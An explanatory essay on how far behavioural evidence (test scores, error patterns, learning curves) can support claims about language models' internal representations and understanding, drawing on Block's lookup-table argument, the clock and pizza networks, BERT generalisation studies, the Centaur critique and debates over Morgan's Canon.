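# What behavioural evidence can establish about internal representations and understanding in language models

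## What is inferred, and from what evidence?

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and today's chatbots are large language models with further training. People credit these systems with knowledge, models of the world and sometimes understanding, mostly because of how they behave. They pass examinations, make some mistakes and avoid others, and improve with training. Behavioural evidence is what an observer can gather from a model's inputs and outputs alone, but people often use it to draw conclusions about what happens between the two.

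*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) traces the debate over whether behaviour can show that a machine thinks to Alan Turing and the philosopher John Searle. Turing suggested a behavioural test for machine thinking in 1950, and Searle argued in 1980 that no amount of behavioural success could settle the question. The debate is less hypothetical now that models pass Turing's test and many others. Researchers can also examine a model's inner workings, which neither man could do.

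### How training produces a language model

Developers start with a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. At first the weights are random. The developers then run text through the network in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The size of the network's error is the loss:

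loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens and P is the probability the network gave to the actual next token, given the ones before it. A network that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. One that spread its probability evenly over ten candidates, including the right one, would have a loss of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10). According to van Duijn and colleagues, the training text often contains trillions of tokens, and models range from millions of weights to more than a trillion.

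The weights normally stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they differ from one input to the next. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights that developers save during training so that they can later test the model as it was at that point. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as questions with good answers, and it turns a program that only continues text into one that follows instructions.

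The people who train a language model don't write down a rule for addition or decide where the network should store the capital of France. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Even a model's makers therefore have to infer what it has learned.

### What researchers observe and what they conclude

The most familiar behavioural evidence is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. Barez and colleagues similarly define the behavioural study of a model as looking at pairs of inputs and outputs on a finite test set and treating everything in between as a black box.

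A total score doesn't show which items a model got wrong, but the pattern of its errors does. van Duijn and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, had to decipher messages in a simple code. It succeeded in 51% of cases when the solution was a probable English sentence and in 13% when the solution was an improbable one. The same rule decodes both kinds of message, so a system that simply applied it should not have shown a gap that large. The gap is the most informative part of the result, and an average over both kinds of message would have hidden it. Newer models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer, do much better on such tasks, though their accuracy still varies with the probability of the output.

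Behaviour also changes over training. Giving the same test to successive checkpoints produces a learning curve, which plots performance against the amount of training, data or practice. The loss is also behavioural evidence, because it depends only on the probabilities that the model outputs. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes how the error of neural networks falls as a power law in the amount of data, the number of weights and the computing budget. Each tenfold increase divides the error by roughly the same factor, and this pattern holds over five to six orders of magnitude.

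People draw conclusions of very different strength from this evidence. With addition, the weakest conclusion is that the model has a general ability to add, including sums it has not met before. A stronger one is that the model has a particular internal representation, such as a state that stands for the digit to be carried into the next column. The strongest is that the model understands addition. As a working definition, to understand something is to grasp what it is about and what follows from it, well enough to cope with cases one has not been prepared for. Philosophers disagree about whether behaviour could ever establish understanding in this sense.

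Researchers can easily move from the modest conclusion to the boldest without noticing. *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026) observes that language research has mostly studied meaning through tasks that people believe require understanding, and that researchers commonly call the capacity behind the results "understanding". Readers may then accept the bolder conclusion partly because of the field's name, when they should be relying on evidence. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes the stricter practice of counting successful output as one part of the case for a cognitive ability and stating what further evidence the claim needs. It gives the reason that the same evidence can fit several incompatible explanations, a problem called underdetermination.

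Even the modest conclusion that a model has an ability goes beyond its test score. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the capacity a system has, from performance, what it shows on a particular occasion. A claim about ability is a claim about competence, which has to be inferred from performance on tests. A child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because the wording of the question confused her, and van Duijn and colleagues point out that a language model can fail for similarly incidental reasons, such as the required answer format. Conversely, a pupil who has memorised the answer key performs well without the competence.

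### What counts as an internal representation

Machine-learning researchers use "representation" loosely, for more or less anything between a network's input and its output. In that sense every working network has representations, so the claim that a network has them is empty. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives the claim content by setting three conditions. A pattern of activity inside a model represents a property of the input if it carries information about that property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the activity could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

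One of Harding's examples is the sentence "The man with the children … at us", with the verb missing. BERT, an early language model from Google, correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", although the nearest noun is plural. One possible explanation is that BERT represents whether each noun is singular or plural.

The information condition has an exact form. Write Z for the property, here singular or plural, and h for the activations. The information that h carries about Z is

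I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once the activations are known. If singular and plural are equally common, the uncertainty beforehand is one bit. Activations that settle the question carry the whole bit, and activations that have nothing to do with the number of the noun carry none.

Almost everything correlates with something, so carrying information is weak evidence of representation. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the example of a street map of Toronto, which carries information about the ink in stock at the printing works as well as about the streets. A traveller uses the map only to find the streets, so it serves as a representation of the streets and not of the ink. In the BERT case, the model would count as using the information about number if weakening that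 information, while leaving everything else unchanged, made it worse at choosing the verb.

The possibility of error separates a false representation from a missing one. If the activations have no relation to the number of the noun, BERT does not represent number. If they normally track it but this time mark "man" as plural, and BERT therefore prefers "wave", then BERT has misrepresented the sentence, and shifting the activations towards singular should improve its answer. Yetman's definition also requires information and a causal role in behaviour, but it does not require the possibility of error. That condition still seems worth keeping here, because a state that can be wrong in a particular way should produce a particular kind of mistake, which an observer can see from outside.

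Researchers can test these conditions directly with probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a model's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to the activations, made to see whether behaviour changes as predicted. An ablation is an intervention that removes or weakens the information about one property. Roughly, probes give evidence about whether the information is there, and interventions give evidence about whether the system uses it. Both can mislead. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model chose competently between two actions, but a probe did no better than simple baselines at finding the target signal. The paper warns against taking that result as proof that no representation exists.

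A representation in this sense is much less than understanding. Yetman argues that representations drive at least some of what language models do, but stays neutral on whether they amount to knowledge, belief or concepts.

### How much a right answer is worth

Yetman describes the dispute over language models as one between two explanations of their success. One is that the models process information using representations, and the other is that they memorise and look things up in what amounts to an enormous table with some randomness in it. Addition is a simple example of this dispute, with numbers that anyone can check.

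Suppose a model answers sums either from a memorised table or by a general procedure for adding. The table gives the right answer to 95% of the sums that occurred in training and 5% of those that did not. The procedure gives the right answer to 95% of both, because a model that is competent at adding can still make slips in performance. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over the other. It is the probability of the result if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

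| Result | Probability under the procedure | Probability under the table | Ratio, procedure to table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, sum from training | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 to 1 |
| Wrong answer, sum from training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 to 1 |
| Right answer, new sum | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 |
| Wrong answer, new sum | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1 to 19 |

Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the new odds. A sceptic who starts at 99 to 1 against the procedure should move to about 5 to 1 against after one right answer to a new sum, and to between 3 and 4 to 1 in favour after a second. Evidence changes the odds only when the hypotheses predict different results, so a million right answers to sums from the training text would have left this sceptic at 99 to 1 against.

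The same arithmetic shows how a total score can hide the difference between the procedure and the table. On a test of 90 old sums and 10 new ones, the procedure should get about 95 right and the table about 86. Both scores are respectable, and the gap between them comes entirely from the 10 new sums.

Tests of real models show a contrast similar to the one between old and new sums. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports that language models score high by human standards at judging whether one sentence follows from another when the test items resemble the training material, but that their scores drop quickly when the items do not. This drop counts against a fully general ability, but it does not establish that the models use a lookup table, because a rule that works only for familiar kinds of sentence would produce the same drop.

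A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. Consider a model that adds each column correctly but never carries. It gets 42 + 31 right even if the sum is new, as would a model with the full procedure. Correct answers to such sums would refute the hypothesis of a memorised table, but however many there were, they would not rule out the defective rule. On 47 + 38, a model that never carries will answer 75 instead of 85. Suppose it does so 95% of the time, while the full procedure gives some wrong answer 5% of the time and gives 75 only 1% of the time. An answer of 75 then favours the defective rule by 95 to 1. Recording only that the answer was wrong would reduce the ratio to about 20 to 1, so a pattern of errors can be stronger evidence than a score.

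Multiplying ratios also assumes that each answer is an independent test, but ten new sums that need no carrying are closer to one test repeated ten times. With a real model, the probabilities are also estimates, often rough ones, because outsiders seldom know exactly which items were in the training text.

The likelihood ratio also depends on which hypotheses are compared. A right answer to a new sum favours a general procedure over a lookup table by 19 to 1, but it doesn't help distinguish a general procedure that keeps the carried digit in an internal state from one that reaches the same totals by another route. Both procedures give the right answer to 95% of new sums, so the ratio between them is 1 to 1.

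## Can two systems behave alike and differ inside?

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine to argue that two systems could give the same answer to every question even though only one was intelligent.

### Block's table of conversations

Suppose programmers write down every possible conversation of up to an hour, keep only those in which one party always replies sensibly, and store them in a machine. When a person types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that remark and prints the reply that follows. After each further remark, it finds one that opens with the whole exchange so far and prints the next reply, until the hour is up. The machine converses as well as a person does, but it does so only by searching a list.

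Block argued against the view that intelligence is nothing more than a capacity for certain behaviour, but first he strengthened it. Turing's test relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum had written a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore dropped the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. The table gives the machine that capacity for an hour. If the machine is nevertheless unintelligent, the definition is wrong, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, a thesis Block called psychologism.

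Psychologism doesn't require an intelligent system to work the way people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans and exchange journals and films with them, but turn out to have very different psychological mechanisms. He thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He thinks many kinds of processing could support intelligence, but not searching a list. A behaviourist can reject that last judgement, and can also point out that the machine's behaviour would eventually reveal the difference, since it has no responses stored for the sixty-first minute.

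### What the size of the table rules out

Nobody could build Block's machine. Even if each word had only two sensible continuations, a 1,000-word conversation could run in about 10³⁰¹ ways, and the observable universe contains only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

The same reply works for addition, where the numbers are easier to check. All the sums of two numbers below 100 fit into 10,000 entries, which a language model could easily store. The sums of two twenty-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰. A model with a trillion weights that somehow kept one answer in each weight would cover one of these sums in 10²⁸. A training text of trillions of tokens couldn't have contained many more than that either. So a model that reliably adds random twenty-digit numbers is not using a complete table. (The table is also an absurdly long description of addition, and length of description is one measure of how simple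 an explanation is.)

That still leaves defective rules, such as the one that never carries, and patchworks of heuristics, partial rules that each work in some cases. Consider a rule that adds each column, including any 1 carried into it, but carries a 1 out only when the column's own two digits add up to ten or more. For 147 + 258 it gives 305 instead of 405, because the middle digits, 4 and 5, add up to only 9 and the rule ignores the 1 carried from 7 + 8 when deciding whether to carry again. A few hundred entries would be enough to store this rule. It gets over 95% of the sums of two numbers below 100 right, and about 40% of the sums of two random twenty-digit numbers. No feasible table could come close to 40%, so someone who had considered only the table and the full procedure might well conclude that the system uses the full procedure and makes some slips.

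### Clock and pizza

Real networks also reach the same answers in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 10 + 3 = 1. Their clock face had 59 numbers instead of 12. Their two main networks were one-layer transformers, very small versions of the kind of network used in today's language models. Model B had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer adjust how much it draws on each token. In Model A, the researchers held attention constant.

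Both networks learned to place the numbers around a circle, storing the number a as the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w is the angle between one number and the next. They then used these points in different ways.

Model B used what Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. It multiplies the coordinates of the two points and combines the products using identities from school trigonometry, such as

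cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb = cos w(a + b)

This adds the two angles, much as one would turn a clock hand by a hours and then by b hours. The network then gives every candidate answer c a score, which is highest when c is the right answer:

clock score = cos w(a + b − c)

Model A used the pizza algorithm, which never multiplies the two inputs together. It averages the two points, and the result is the midpoint between them, somewhere inside the circle. On a twelve-hour face the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint of 1 and 5. The midpoint of 7 and 11 lies in the direction of 9, on the same line through the centre. All three pairs add up to 6 on the clock. Each possible sum has its own line, and the area closest to a line forms a pair of opposite pizza slices, so the network can read off the answer from the slice that contains the midpoint. Its scores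 are

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. On the twelve-hour face it is 0.87 for 2 and 4, 0.5 for 1 and 5, and zero for 1 and 7, which lie opposite each other. Every opposite pair has its midpoint at the centre, whatever its sum, so the midpoint on a single circle can't determine the sum for those pairs. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite still cause errors. Model A compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

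Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart in several ways. The score for the right answer should depend on the difference between the two inputs under the pizza formula, but not under the clock formula. On a measure that runs from 0, where the difference accounts for all the variation in the score, to 1, where it accounts for none, Model A came out at 0.17 and Model B at 0.85. The researchers also calculated how the scores would respond to a small change in each input's stored point. The two inputs should have identical effects in a pizza network, because the network averages them first. The similarity between their effects was 99% in Model A and 33% in Model B.

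They then removed all but one circle. Model A's overall accuracy fell to 33%, and to zero for certain differences between the inputs, while Model B's accuracy did not vary with the difference. With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in Model A's scores, but the clock formula still accounted for about 75%. A fairly good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model uses an algorithm unless researchers have also tested rival algorithms.

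One of these tests, checking whether the score depends on the difference, needs only inputs and outputs. An observer could find this dependence without looking inside the networks by recording the scores behind their answers, but would miss it by recording only the answers. Some systems seem to behave alike only because observers have recorded too little of their behaviour.

It is also debatable how different the two networks are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which can identify a number from its remainders under several divisors. Roughly, each circle narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. The paper illustrates this for Model A with three neurons, one from each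 of three groups. If the argument is right, the networks share an overall algorithm but implement it differently, so even internal evidence can support more than one description.

### The same function with different hidden activity

Clock and pizza arose in networks with different designs, but a single design also leaves a great deal open. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, work this out for a very simple network with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂. The first layer turns an input x into hidden activity h = W₁x, and the second turns h into the output W₂h. Now take any invertible matrix G, which means that another matrix, G⁻¹, undoes its effect. Multiply the first layer by G and let the second layer undo it:

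(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁) = W₂(G⁻¹G)W₁ = W₂W₁

The new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, but its hidden activity is Gh instead of h. The table shows three networks that take two numbers and return their sum and difference. The second and third are made from the first using two different choices of G, and in both, the first layer equals G.

| Network | First layer (rows) | Hidden activity for input (3, 2) | Second layer (rows) | Output |
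|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (3, 2) | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (5, 1) |
| Second | (1, 1), (1, −1) | (5, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (5, 1) |
| Third | (10, 0), (0, 0.1) | (30, 0.2) | (0.1, 10), (0.1, −10) | (5, 1) |

In the original network, the hidden layer only copies the inputs, and the second layer does the arithmetic. In the second network, the first layer does the arithmetic. A researcher looking for a hidden unit that represents the sum would find one only in the second network, but she could not tell the two networks apart by testing their behaviour.

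The nonlinear networks used in practice can also differ inside while giving the same answers. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights until its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its answers on the whole training set.

Some of these solutions are much more fragile than others. Suppose the weight of 0.1 in the third network's first layer drifts up by 0.1. The network now gives the sum of 3 and 2 as 7. The same drift in the corresponding weight of the original network gives 5.2. Braun and colleagues prove that noise in the inputs can't separate networks like these, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁. Accuracy on new inputs can't separate them either. Noise in the weights can, because the error it adds grows with

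‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where X contains the training inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The most robust networks make this quantity as small as possible. In those networks the training data fix how similar the hidden activity is for any two training inputs, and only a rotation or reflection of the whole pattern remains free.

So robustness to noise in the weights rules out the lopsided third network. It doesn't show whether a hidden unit stands for the sum, because the G that produced the second network is a reflection combined with a change of scale. Braun and colleagues suggest that training methods that favour small weights may lead networks to the robust solutions. That would be an inductive bias, a tendency to adopt one kind of rule when several fit the data, and researchers would have to show it for each kind of network.

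A more demanding task also narrows the range of possible representations. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove that if two representations carry the same information about a detailed task, they also carry the same information about any coarser task derived from it, but the reverse doesn't hold. Two networks may be equally good at naming digits while only one encodes the slant of the handwriting, and a task that required identifying the slant would reveal the difference. But even a task that required every detail of the input wouldn't determine how the information is arranged, because an invertible G can rearrange it without losing any.

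### Networks with equal scores

The algebra shows that networks with the same behaviour can differ inside, but not that ordinary training produces such differences. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) tested whether training does so, using 20 pairs of small image-recognition networks. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the opposite order. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same sequence, for 10,000 updates. Mutlu counted a pair as matched once both networks reached 97% accuracy and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen of the 20 pairs met this criterion.

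Mutlu compared the networks' hidden activity using a standard similarity measure and converted the result into a history score, where zero means perfect agreement. The matched pairs averaged 0.139. In a separate run of five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared updates, so longer training together had not removed the difference. The score was 0.162 when the two histories contained the same digits and differed only in whether the upright or the rotated images came first. He also trained new classifiers on the frozen hidden activity, with 500 labelled examples per digit. Their accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two histories, so the networks held practically the same information about the digits but arranged it differently.

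It's hard to judge how large 0.139 is, because the study has no comparison group of networks that differ only in their random starting weights. The networks are also tiny, and the study doesn't show that language models keep similar traces. The matched networks didn't behave identically either. After 10,000 updates, each got about 1.5% of the test images wrong, and the two disagreed on 2.7% of images. If both figures come from the same images, the networks' errors hardly overlapped. Comparing their answers image by image would have shown this difference, although their accuracies were almost equal.

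McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found large differences between models with nearly equal test scores. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, they fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of their final layer and the random order of the training examples. On the standard test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. They were then tested on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first. Accuracy on these ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

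A score of zero is more informative than a score near 50%, which a model could get by guessing. A model that is wrong every time is following some rule, and treating each sentence as an unordered "bag of words" would produce exactly this result. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that some of the 100 models used grammatical structure and did relatively well on sentences with the same words in a different order, while others relied on something close to a bag of words and failed badly. BERT is an old model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the experiment still shows that models with similar scores on one test can follow very different rules.

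### A model that predicts human choices

Similar behaviour can also suggest that a model and a human have similar minds. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model from Meta with 70 billion weights, to predict what people choose in psychology experiments. They trained it on more than ten million decisions from 160 experiments and present the resulting model, Centaur, as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, their case is that Centaur predicts human choices well, still does so when a task has a new cover story, and has internal activity that became more aligned with human brain activity after the fine-tuning.

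The LAPITHS critique accepts that Centaur predicts human choices well but rejects the inference that it processes information as humans do. Binz and colleagues trained the model to match human choices, so we should expect a close match whatever mechanism produces it. To support this point, the critics used the two-step task, which features prominently in the case for Centaur. A player chooses one of two rockets, each of which usually flies to one planet but goes to the other 30% of the time. On arrival, the player chooses between two aliens, who may hand over treasure. Each alien's chance of doing so changes slowly over the game.

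The critics gave several general-purpose models a file about the task to consult, without fine-tuning them on human choices, and compared them with published results. The measure is the average loss per decision, which the right-hand column converts into a typical probability for the choice a person made.

| System | Loss per decision | Typical probability of the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 | 60% |
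| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 | 58% |
| Psychologists' model of the task | 0.61 | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 without fine-tuning | 0.63 | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, payoffs withheld | 0.67 | 51% |
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 50% |

The other models with the file scored between 0.55 and 0.58, close to Centaur's score, but the file gave them an unfair advantage. For each trial, it listed where each rocket would fly and which aliens would hand over treasure, which no participant could have known when choosing. When the critics withheld the payoffs for the current trial, the two models they retested fell almost to the level of guessing. The critics also had to estimate the models' probabilities from repeated answers, whereas Centaur's came directly from the model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that general-purpose models predict people as well as Centaur does, but it illustrates the critics'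 main point, because a system came close to Centaur's score by relying on information that people didn't have.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* also checks Centaur for four features of human learning in this task and finds only one, the ability to hold information between the first choice and the outcome. One of the missing features is an explicit calculation that combines the odds of reaching each planet with the value of what is there. The critics base this conclusion on the model's design, not on probes or interventions, so they haven't ruled out that Centaur learned to represent those odds in its activations. Even if they are right, they have shown only that Centaur works differently from people, as Block's Martians do. It may still have some competence of its own.

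In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested how reliably prediction can identify the mechanism behind behaviour. They fitted twenty vision models to 4.5 million human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They then used each model in turn to generate artificial judgements, refitted all twenty to those, and checked whether the model that had generated the data predicted them best. It did in less than 80% of cases, even with millions of judgements. Picking a model at random would succeed 5% of the time, so good prediction is evidence about the mechanism. But the model that generated the data was always among the twenty candidates, and when the data come from people, nobody can assume that any of the candidates has the right mechanism.

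Centaur's success supports more modest conclusions. It predicts choices well under a new cover story, which is evidence that it did not just memorise the wording of the original. When it plays the game by itself, it also reproduces the split between people who plan using the rockets' odds and people who mostly repeat what was rewarded. And because it predicts choices in this task better than the psychologists' model, those choices must contain some regularity that the psychologists' model leaves out.

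## Should the simplest explanation be preferred?

When several mechanisms could have produced the same behaviour, choosing the simplest seems sensible. Psychologists who study animals have argued about this policy for more than a century, because they also have to infer what happens inside an animal from its behaviour.

### Morgan's Canon

Conwy Lloyd Morgan, one of the founders of comparative psychology, had a dog that could open a gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan's explanation was that the dog had once lifted the latch by accident and then learned to repeat the movement that let it out, though a visitor might have concluded that it understood latches. In 1894 he turned this caution into a general rule, which psychologists now call Morgan's Canon: nobody should explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it.

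As Thomas (2019) recounts in *Morgan's Canon*, Morgan reworded the rule in 1903 because people were already misunderstanding it. He wrote of processes instead of faculties, and gave a lower process priority only if it could "fairly" account for the behaviour. He also added that researchers may still appeal to a higher process if they have independent evidence that the animal has it. If other experiments had shown that the dog could reason about simple machines, the Canon would not have ruled out such reasoning as an explanation of how it opened the latch.

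Morgan did not see his Canon as a case of Ockham's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than one needs. He thought that the simplest explanation of a clever dog's behaviour was often that it reasons as a person would, but that simplicity "is no necessary criterion of truth". Many people nevertheless treat the Canon as a case of the razor, and Thomas found that 18 of 32 textbooks on the history of psychology presented it as a rule of simplicity.

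### Simplest in what respect?

Researchers have variously read the Canon as a preference for the fewest mental processes, for the fewest evolutionary changes, or for associative learning (forming links between events, or between an action and its result) over reasoning. Others read it as a guard against anthropomorphism, or crediting animals with human traits.

These readings can lead to opposite conclusions. In experiments that Melis, Call and Tomasello published in 2006, a person removed food when they saw or heard a chimpanzee reach for it, and the chimpanzees switched to approaches that the person could not detect. The chimpanzees may have represented what the person could see and hear, which psychologists call mindreading, or they may only have learned how people behave before food disappears, which is behaviour reading.

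| Reading of the Canon | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest processes | Behaviour reading | Both sides accept that chimpanzees track behaviour, so mindreading is an addition |
| Fewest evolutionary changes | Mindreading | Humans and chimpanzees could have inherited one mechanism from a common ancestor |
| Association before reasoning | Behaviour reading | A learned link between a person's behaviour and the loss of food may be enough |
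| Guard against anthropomorphism | No mindreading yet | Researchers must first exclude the less human-like explanation |

Even under one interpretation of simplicity, the result can depend on what is counted. Defenders of mindreading argue that behaviour reading needs a different learned rule for each new experiment, whereas a single ability to represent what others see would cover them all. The evolutionary count also depends on what the common ancestor could do. If it could already read behaviour, the two hypotheses tie, because each requires mindreading to evolve only once, either before the two lineages split or afterwards in the human one.

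In *Cognitive Simplicity as an Idealization*, Voudouris lists nine definitions of simplicity from this literature and argues that they conflict. One of his cases is a pair of computer models that Brea, Clayton and Gerstner built of food-storing birds in the crow family. One model replays memories of past retrievals before it decides where to put food. The other only strengthens its preference for places where food was still good and weakens it for places where food was gone. Both models accounted for the results of 28 experiments. The model without replay is simpler by most of the nine definitions, but calling it simpler adds nothing to the evidence. Voudouris concludes that simplicity helps researchers think of rival explanations but should play no part in choosing between them. In this case, the search for a simpler account did produce a rival detailed enough to test.

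### When simplicity is evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober takes a less sweeping view. He argues that where simplicity legitimately guides a scientific choice, some other consideration usually does the real work, and Fitzpatrick, in *Against Morgan's Canon*, agrees. The clearest example is a formula that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable quantities in a hypothesis, and L is the probability the hypothesis gives to the data when those quantities are set to their best-fitting values. A lower AIC is better. Each extra quantity adds 2 to the AIC, so it is worth including only if the better fit lowers the AIC by more than 2.

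Suppose a language model gets 60 of 100 sums right in digits and 65 of 100 right in words. One hypothesis is that its accuracy is the same for both formats (k = 1). The other allows a separate accuracy for each (k = 2).

| Right answers, digits and words | AIC, one accuracy | AIC, two accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 65 out of 100 | 266.6 | 268.1 |
| 600 and 650 out of 1,000 | 2,648.3 | 2,644.9 |

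The hypothesis of a single accuracy has the better AIC score with 200 answers, but separate accuracies score better with 2,000, even though the percentages are the same. AIC estimates how well a fitted hypothesis will predict new data of the same kind. Extra adjustable quantities fit some of the chance variation in the old data, which won't recur, and AIC's penalty for them corrects for this. That is a good reason to prefer the simpler hypothesis on the smaller test. The hypothesis could still be false, because the model's two accuracies might really differ by five points and 200 answers might be too few to measure the difference usefully.

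This reasoning doesn't carry over to the Canon, because a "lower" explanation doesn't necessarily have fewer adjustable quantities. Fitzpatrick notes that an associative explanation may need more assumptions about the animal's past experience.

Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish two properties that scientists call parsimony. A hypothesis can have few components, such as causes or mechanisms, or it can be tightly constrained, so that few possible results would fit it. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and charged matter, has many components but makes very precise predictions. "The model understands addition" is nearly the reverse. It has one component, but unless somebody spells out what follows from it, right answers can be explained as understanding and wrong ones as slips. The hypothesis that a model never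 carries digits when adding is much easier to refute.

Dubova and colleagues also describe cases where complexity has served science better, such as predicting protein shapes and improving climate forecasts. Simplifying assumptions make predictions more robust when they are right, but wrong ones prevent a model from capturing the pattern in the data. Models with more parameters than data points can also predict surprisingly well, so the number of weights in a language model is a poor guide to the complexity of the rule it has learned. I think their example of two drugs is the most useful part of the discussion for this question. It may be reasonable to start by assuming that an untested drug has no effect, but not that aspirin has no side effects, because people already know that aspirin acts on the body.

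### Who carries the burden of proof?

Fitzpatrick points out that people use the Canon to support two different conclusions. Some hold that when a higher and a lower explanation both fit the data, researchers should accept the lower one. Others hold only that researchers should not yet accept the higher one.

If both explanations make the result equally probable, the result doesn't change the odds between them, so the bolder policy makes sense only if the lower explanation was already more probable. Some defenders of the Canon say that it always is, because simple processes are common among animals and sophisticated ones are rare. Fitzpatrick replies that this depends on the animal. Fruit flies probably don't think about their own thoughts, since their brains are tiny, but the same assumption is much weaker for chimpanzees, because their close relatives, humans, certainly do. Researchers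 also can't yet say how rare such abilities are, because they have only begun to look for them.

Morgan had his own argument for the general rule. Philosophers have mostly thought it fatally flawed, but Clatterbuck and Sober (2025) disagree in *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon*. Morgan assumed that any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. On those assumptions, if the lower faculty already accounts for everything an animal does, a higher one would have brought no advantage and so would not have evolved. This gives a reason to think the higher faculty is absent, not just unproven. But the argument applies only if the lower faculty accounts for all of the animal's behaviour. Explaining one experiment by the lower faculty doesn't rule out that the animal needs the higher one for other behaviour.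 Clatterbuck and Sober say that defending the Canon is not their main aim.

Fitzpatrick would replace the Canon with evidentialism, the principle that researchers should not endorse any explanation, higher or lower, unless the total evidence favours it over the alternatives. That evidence can include facts about the animal's brain, way of life and relatives as well as its behaviour. He objects even to the cautious version of the Canon, because it demands extra care only for higher explanations. Psychologists once assumed that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour, with no better justification than others had for crediting dogs with reason. A bias towards lower explanations can also stop research too soon. Karl von Frisch spent decades establishing that honeybees tell one another where food is, and at any point he could have settled for the explanation that bees follow the scent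 of returning foragers.

The Canon does nothing to prevent two errors. The primatologist Frans de Waal coined "anthropodenial" for the first, which is rejecting human-like explanations of animal behaviour regardless of the evidence. Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the second, which is judging animals against an exaggerated view of human thought. Gilestro (2026), in *The Mimicry Trap*, points out that people rely heavily on rules of thumb and pattern matching. If an animal fails a test for doing the same, many humans would fail it too.

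Gilestro, who studies insects, also describes an experiment in which bumblebees watched another bee roll a ball to a target for sugar. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball, although they had seen a more distant one move. A bee that only copied what it saw should have chosen the distant ball. The result counts against simple copying regardless of what one thinks bees can do, which makes it the kind of evidence evidentialists ask for.

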